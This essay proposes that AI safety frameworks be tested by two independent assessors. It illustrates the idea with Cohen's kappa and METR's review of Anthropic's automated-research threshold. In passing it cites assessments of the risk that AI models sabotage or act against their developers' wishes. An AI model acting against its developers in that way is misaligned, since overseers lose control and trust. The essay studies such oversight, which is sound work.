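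This reasoning applies to only part of a safety framework. Anthropic divides its framework into two columns because of a collective action problem: if one developer paused to add safeguards while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace. The industry column therefore works best if everyone adopts it at once, as with measures against forged addresses. But one company can carry out most of the other column alone, and outsiders can watch how it goes.

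An IETF best practice also usually records something operators have already tried. A safety framework sets rules for situations that have rarely or never occurred, so there is more reason to test its text. The test doesn't have to delay adoption, because assessors can apply the text to last year's model and evidence while the company follows it.

### A trial with two organizations and two assessors

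The nearest equivalent to two independent implementations is for two organizations to apply the text and two assessors to judge the same evidence separately:

1. Two organizations that didn't write the text each apply it to one of their AI systems. They log every question it leaves open.
2. Each organization puts its evidence (policies, test results, access logs, minutes) into a file and stops adding to it.
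3. Two assessors from different firms each write down what every commitment requires and what evidence would prove it, before opening the files.
4. The assessors mark each commitment as met, not met or can't tell, citing the evidence they used. They don't talk to each other. A coordinator handles their questions in writing and sends any answer to both.
5. The editors rewrite the clauses that caused disagreement, and a new assessor tries the new wording on the old files.

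The body that publishes the text should pay the assessors, since an assessor paid by the organization under review has a reason to be lenient. If both assessors use AI to go through the files, they should use models from different developers. The contents list of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes a review by Claude of one of its risk assessments. Such a review may catch mistakes, but it can't count as a second reading because Claude is the company's own model.

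A company's own safety framework is normally used only by that company, so its trial needs only the two assessors. A trial of ISO/IEC 42001, or of a code that many companies sign, also needs two organizations to implement it. They matter as much as the assessors because they show whether organizations that didn't write the text can follow it.

Anthropic's first policy had the kind of ambiguities that such a trial would find. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had completed one round of evaluations three days after a three-month interval ended, and that the policy had defined the interval ambiguously. Anthropic had also replaced some placeholder tests, and the policy was unclear about whether that required a formal amendment. Two assessors could easily have disagreed on either point.

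The two assessors would probably have missed a third problem. The policy called for a sixfold safety margin in model scaling, which Anthropic's methods could not establish with confidence. Both assessors would have agreed that this commitment was not met, without revealing that nobody knew how to meet it. An organization trying to follow the clause would have discovered this, which is why step 1 includes a log.

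### Cohen's kappa

Suppose a framework contains 20 commitments. Each assessor marks 14 as met and six as not met, and they agree on 16. The counts must then be:

| | B: met | B: not met |
|---|---|---|
| **A: met** | 12 | 2 |
| **A: not met** | 2 | 4 |

Agreement on 80 percent sounds good, but two assessors who handed out 14 passes at random would often agree as well. Both would pass a given commitment with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and both would fail it with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so they would agree 58 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

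κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) = 0.52

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. By a common rule of thumb, 0.52 is "moderate" agreement, though the labels are arbitrary.

Writing a minimum kappa into the rule would be a mistake. With only 20 commitments, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.9, and narrowing it to 0.1 either way would take around 350 commitments. Kappa also drops sharply when nearly every answer is the same. If each assessor had passed 18 commitments and they had still agreed on 16, chance agreement would be 82 percent and kappa would be −0.11, even though the number of disagreements was unchanged. Kappa is more useful for comparing two drafts of one text on the same evidence, where these distortions largely cancel out.

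The four disagreements tell the editors more than the statistic does. They might be these:

| Commitment | A | B | Cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test models every six months | Met | Not met | A counted from the last test, B from the model's release | State when the period starts |
| Restrict access to the model | Met | Not met | A accepted a written policy, B wanted access logs | Name the evidence required |
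| Protect staff who report concerns | Not met | Met | A overlooked a document | Leave the text alone and correct A's mark |
| Make a strong argument that the risk is low | Not met | Met | The same argument convinced only B | Say who decides, and what happens if assessors split |

The first two clauses need rewriting. The third disagreement comes from a fault in the assessment. The fourth is the hardest to resolve, because more precise wording may not remove it. Anthropic uses the phrase "strong argument" for what developers should provide at every threshold in its industry column. Even if the assessors still disagree, a framework can say that the company must act as though the argument had failed when either of them is unconvinced.

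Editors should also review the other 16 commitments. Assessors who trained at the same firm may agree because they share a habit of accepting a written policy as proof. Comparing what each wrote in step 3 can show where they interpreted a commitment differently but reached the same verdict.

### METR's reading of Anthropic's threshold

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has already done something like a second reading of a real framework by reviewing several of the risk reports in which Anthropic applies its own policy.

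The most disputed clause is the threshold for automated research. One way to reach it is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which version 3.4 of the policy, in force since 8 July 2026, defines by two conditions. Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at double both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that automation contributed a great deal to the doubling, in a way that points to further acceleration.

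Doubling here means making two years of progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, effective scale grows 9 times, so in a doubled year it grows 9 × 9 = 81 times.

The February 2026 version described the threshold as compressing two years of progress into one, and readers pointed out that this could mean doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic ruled out that reading in April. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in informal polls in October, Anthropic staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, but they would put the company far past the threshold under the rejected reading, whereas it was a close call under the intended one.

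| Who judged | When | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, public risk report | August | AI speeds up research significantly, but by less than a factor of 2 |
| Anthropic, private version | August | Best estimate just under 2, but more than 2 is plausible |
| METR | 5 November | Models of mid-July had plausibly crossed the threshold already |
| Anthropic, amended stock-market filing | 10 November | Threshold met, on expected progress |

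Brinsa gives the wording of both August versions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found that the public report had understated the acceleration. One of Anthropic's indicators implied a figure of 1.97, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

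The two readers nearly agreed on the number but reached different conclusions because the clause turns a continuous and very uncertain quantity into a yes or a no, and doesn't specify how to treat an estimate of 1.97. A rewritten clause could count the threshold as met when the range the company considers plausible includes 2. Under that rule, Anthropic would already have had to declare the threshold met in its private August report.

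METR published its own estimate the same day in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), concluding that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on a combined benchmark index rose at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

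Two careful assessors could reach opposite conclusions from these data by choosing different baselines. METR compared recent progress with one earlier period, but the policy requires the fastest stretch of at least three model generations before AI contributed much. Brinsa notes that Anthropic may have had a slow period before late 2025, which would exaggerate the speed-up. If its fastest earlier stretch was 20 percent quicker than METR's baseline, the speed-up falls from 1.9 times to about 1.6, well short of double. The policy should state the baseline period and its rate in advance.

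Cotra (2026), a METR researcher who did not work on the project, went further than the review. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, she judged that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already. Anthropic had said in its filing a few days earlier only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

When Anthropic declared the threshold met, it said it was relying on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows this, and acting early is better than waiting for proof. But an assessor can't check expectations against existing data, as they could observations, so the policy should require a dated forecast, such as "2.3 times the baseline rate by June", that an assessor can examine now and compare with the outcome later.

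METR's work is stronger as a review of Anthropic's reasoning than as a test of the clause's wording, because METR saw Anthropic's answer before forming its own. The second assessor in a trial would read the clause without seeing the first assessor's answer.

An earlier review also shows why assessors should rate the evidence separately from the verdict. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February claim that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. It agreed with the conclusion, but only because of evidence that had appeared since, and it found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". A form that recorded only the verdict would count this as agreement, which would raise kappa.

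### What the redactions hide

In the published assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say where a redaction mattered. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

The benchmark index and its error ranges are public, so outsiders can partly check whether progress has doubled. They can hardly check the rest of the threshold, which requires the doubling to come substantially from automation and seem likely to lead to more. METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI are redacted, according to Cotra, and so is the analysis of possible bottlenecks, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR also saw Anthropic's forecasts for a future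 model, and anyone judging whether a threshold has been met on expected progress would need that sort of evidence.

According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, conceded that the redactions would make METR's work harder for outsiders to verify, but defended them because the missing details have commercial value and might help rival labs speed up. This is a serious argument against publishing the evidence, because a faster race is one of the dangers the policy is meant to limit. But it does not rule out showing the evidence to a second assessor in confidence, as a government institute might see a secret evaluation.

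A second assessment would be expensive but affordable. METR's work took about 28 person-weeks, and METR took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models. A second team could work from the same file without contacting METR and publish a verdict on each part of the threshold. The policy now promises review by at least one disinterested outside expert at this threshold, and the simplest improvement would be to require two.

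The second team would also need good access and freedom to publish. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Other reviews have had less access. For Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR worked from Anthropic's internal report alone. Anthropic could veto publication, though it asked for no redactions. METR expected better terms in future.

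### Legal deadlines

Lawmakers have set dates for AI rules to apply without waiting for tested standards. The EU's AI Act relies on harmonised standards, which are European standards cited by the European Commission in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows one is legally presumed to comply with the rules the standard covers. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, to deliver the standards for high-risk AI systems by 30 April 2025, and they missed the date. The rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026.

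The two bodies responded in October 2025 by allowing delayed drafts to be published after a favorable public enquiry, without the usual final vote. They aimed to finish by the end of 2026. In November 2025 the Commission also proposed postponing the rules. The new dates would depend on when the standards and other support were ready, but would be no later than 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. These dates may change, so they are worth checking against the current text of the Act.

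Under this kind of pressure, a standards body is likely to drop whatever looks optional. None of these steps required a second organization to apply a draft, or two assessors to agree on what it meant. Yet a harmonised standard needs such a test more than most documents do, because following the standard creates a presumption of compliance, which makes a misreading hard to challenge.

California avoided the wait by letting companies write their own safety frameworks. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. The largest developers must publish a framework, explain in it how they have used national and international standards and industry best practice, and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

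A company that can be fined for breaking its own promises has a reason to keep them vague. "We will test regularly" is safer for the company than "we will test every six months". Two assessors would expose the vagueness, because they would disagree about whether the company had kept the first promise or both answer "can't tell". They would also need to ask which document the law covers. Anthropic says in its policy that it deals with SB 53's definitions in separate compliance frameworks, so the text most people read as its safety framework isn't necessarily the one California enforces.

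### Publishing first or testing first

Apart from avoiding delay, the best argument for publishing a framework untested is that readers find its faults without being paid. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023. Readers spotted the ambiguity over researchers' productivity, and the company corrected it within six weeks. A two-assessor trial before publication might have found it too, but the interim framework protected people in the meantime. Outsiders also have nothing to hold a company to if it has no framework.

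Leaving revisions until later is a problem because the company usually makes them itself. After missing the three-month interval by three days, Anthropic clarified the definition and also extended the interval to six months. It said the extension would avoid rushed, lower-quality work, which is plausible, but a company that only wanted to avoid missing the deadline again would do the same. An outside assessor with no stake in the answer would at least have separated the clarification from the extension.

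The argument for running trials first is strongest for thresholds. A company may go years without approaching one, so ordinary use doesn't test the wording until a powerful model is ready and everyone involved has a lot at stake in the answer. At Anthropic, the dispute about what "less than 2" meant came to light in November and concerned models that had existed since mid-July.

Companies should be allowed to publish their own frameworks immediately, with a two-assessor trial on past evidence required within, say, 90 days. For a standard that gives legal protection, the trial should come before the Commission cites it. If the legal date arrives first, companies can still use the draft as guidance, but without the presumption of compliance.

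### Pilot audits and regulatory sandboxes

In 2025, Anthropic ran a pilot audit, a practice assessment with no legal effect, before its policy required one. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk from the company's deployed models was very low but "not fully negligible". Anthropic published two reviews of the report, one by an internal team and one by METR. Having two reviewers assess the same report is close to the design proposed here, although one of them worked for the company.

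In a later, larger pilot, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' wishes. Using one assessor for all four companies makes the results easier to compare, but doesn't show whether another assessor would have judged any of them differently. Having a second assessor repeat the work for just one company would show this at a fraction of the cost.

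In a regulatory sandbox, a public authority supervises a company while the company develops or tests a product for a limited time. The AI Act requires every member state to set up at least one sandbox. A company that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith is protected from fines under the Act, and it receives a report it can use to help show compliance.

| | Pilot audit | Regulatory sandbox |
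|---|---|---|
| Who reads the text | A private assessor | The authority that may later enforce it |
| What it covers | A company's framework and the evidence for it | Usually one AI system |
| Protection for the company | Only what the contract gives | No fines if it follows the guidance in good faith |
| Main weakness | The company usually picks the assessor and controls publication | One authority's reading, which others may not share |

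Pilot audits suit safety frameworks better than sandboxes do, because a framework covers a whole company and its most advanced models, while sandboxes mostly deal with individual products. Anthropic chooses its own assessor, but it has reduced the problem this creates by giving its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, the power to approve the choice.

One advantage of sandboxes is that the enforcer must commit to an interpretation of the law. They could also supply the second assessor at little cost, because all 27 EU member states must apply the same law. If a company let two national authorities examine the same file separately, any difference between their reports would show the Commission which clause to clarify before companies in those countries build their procedures around different interpretations.
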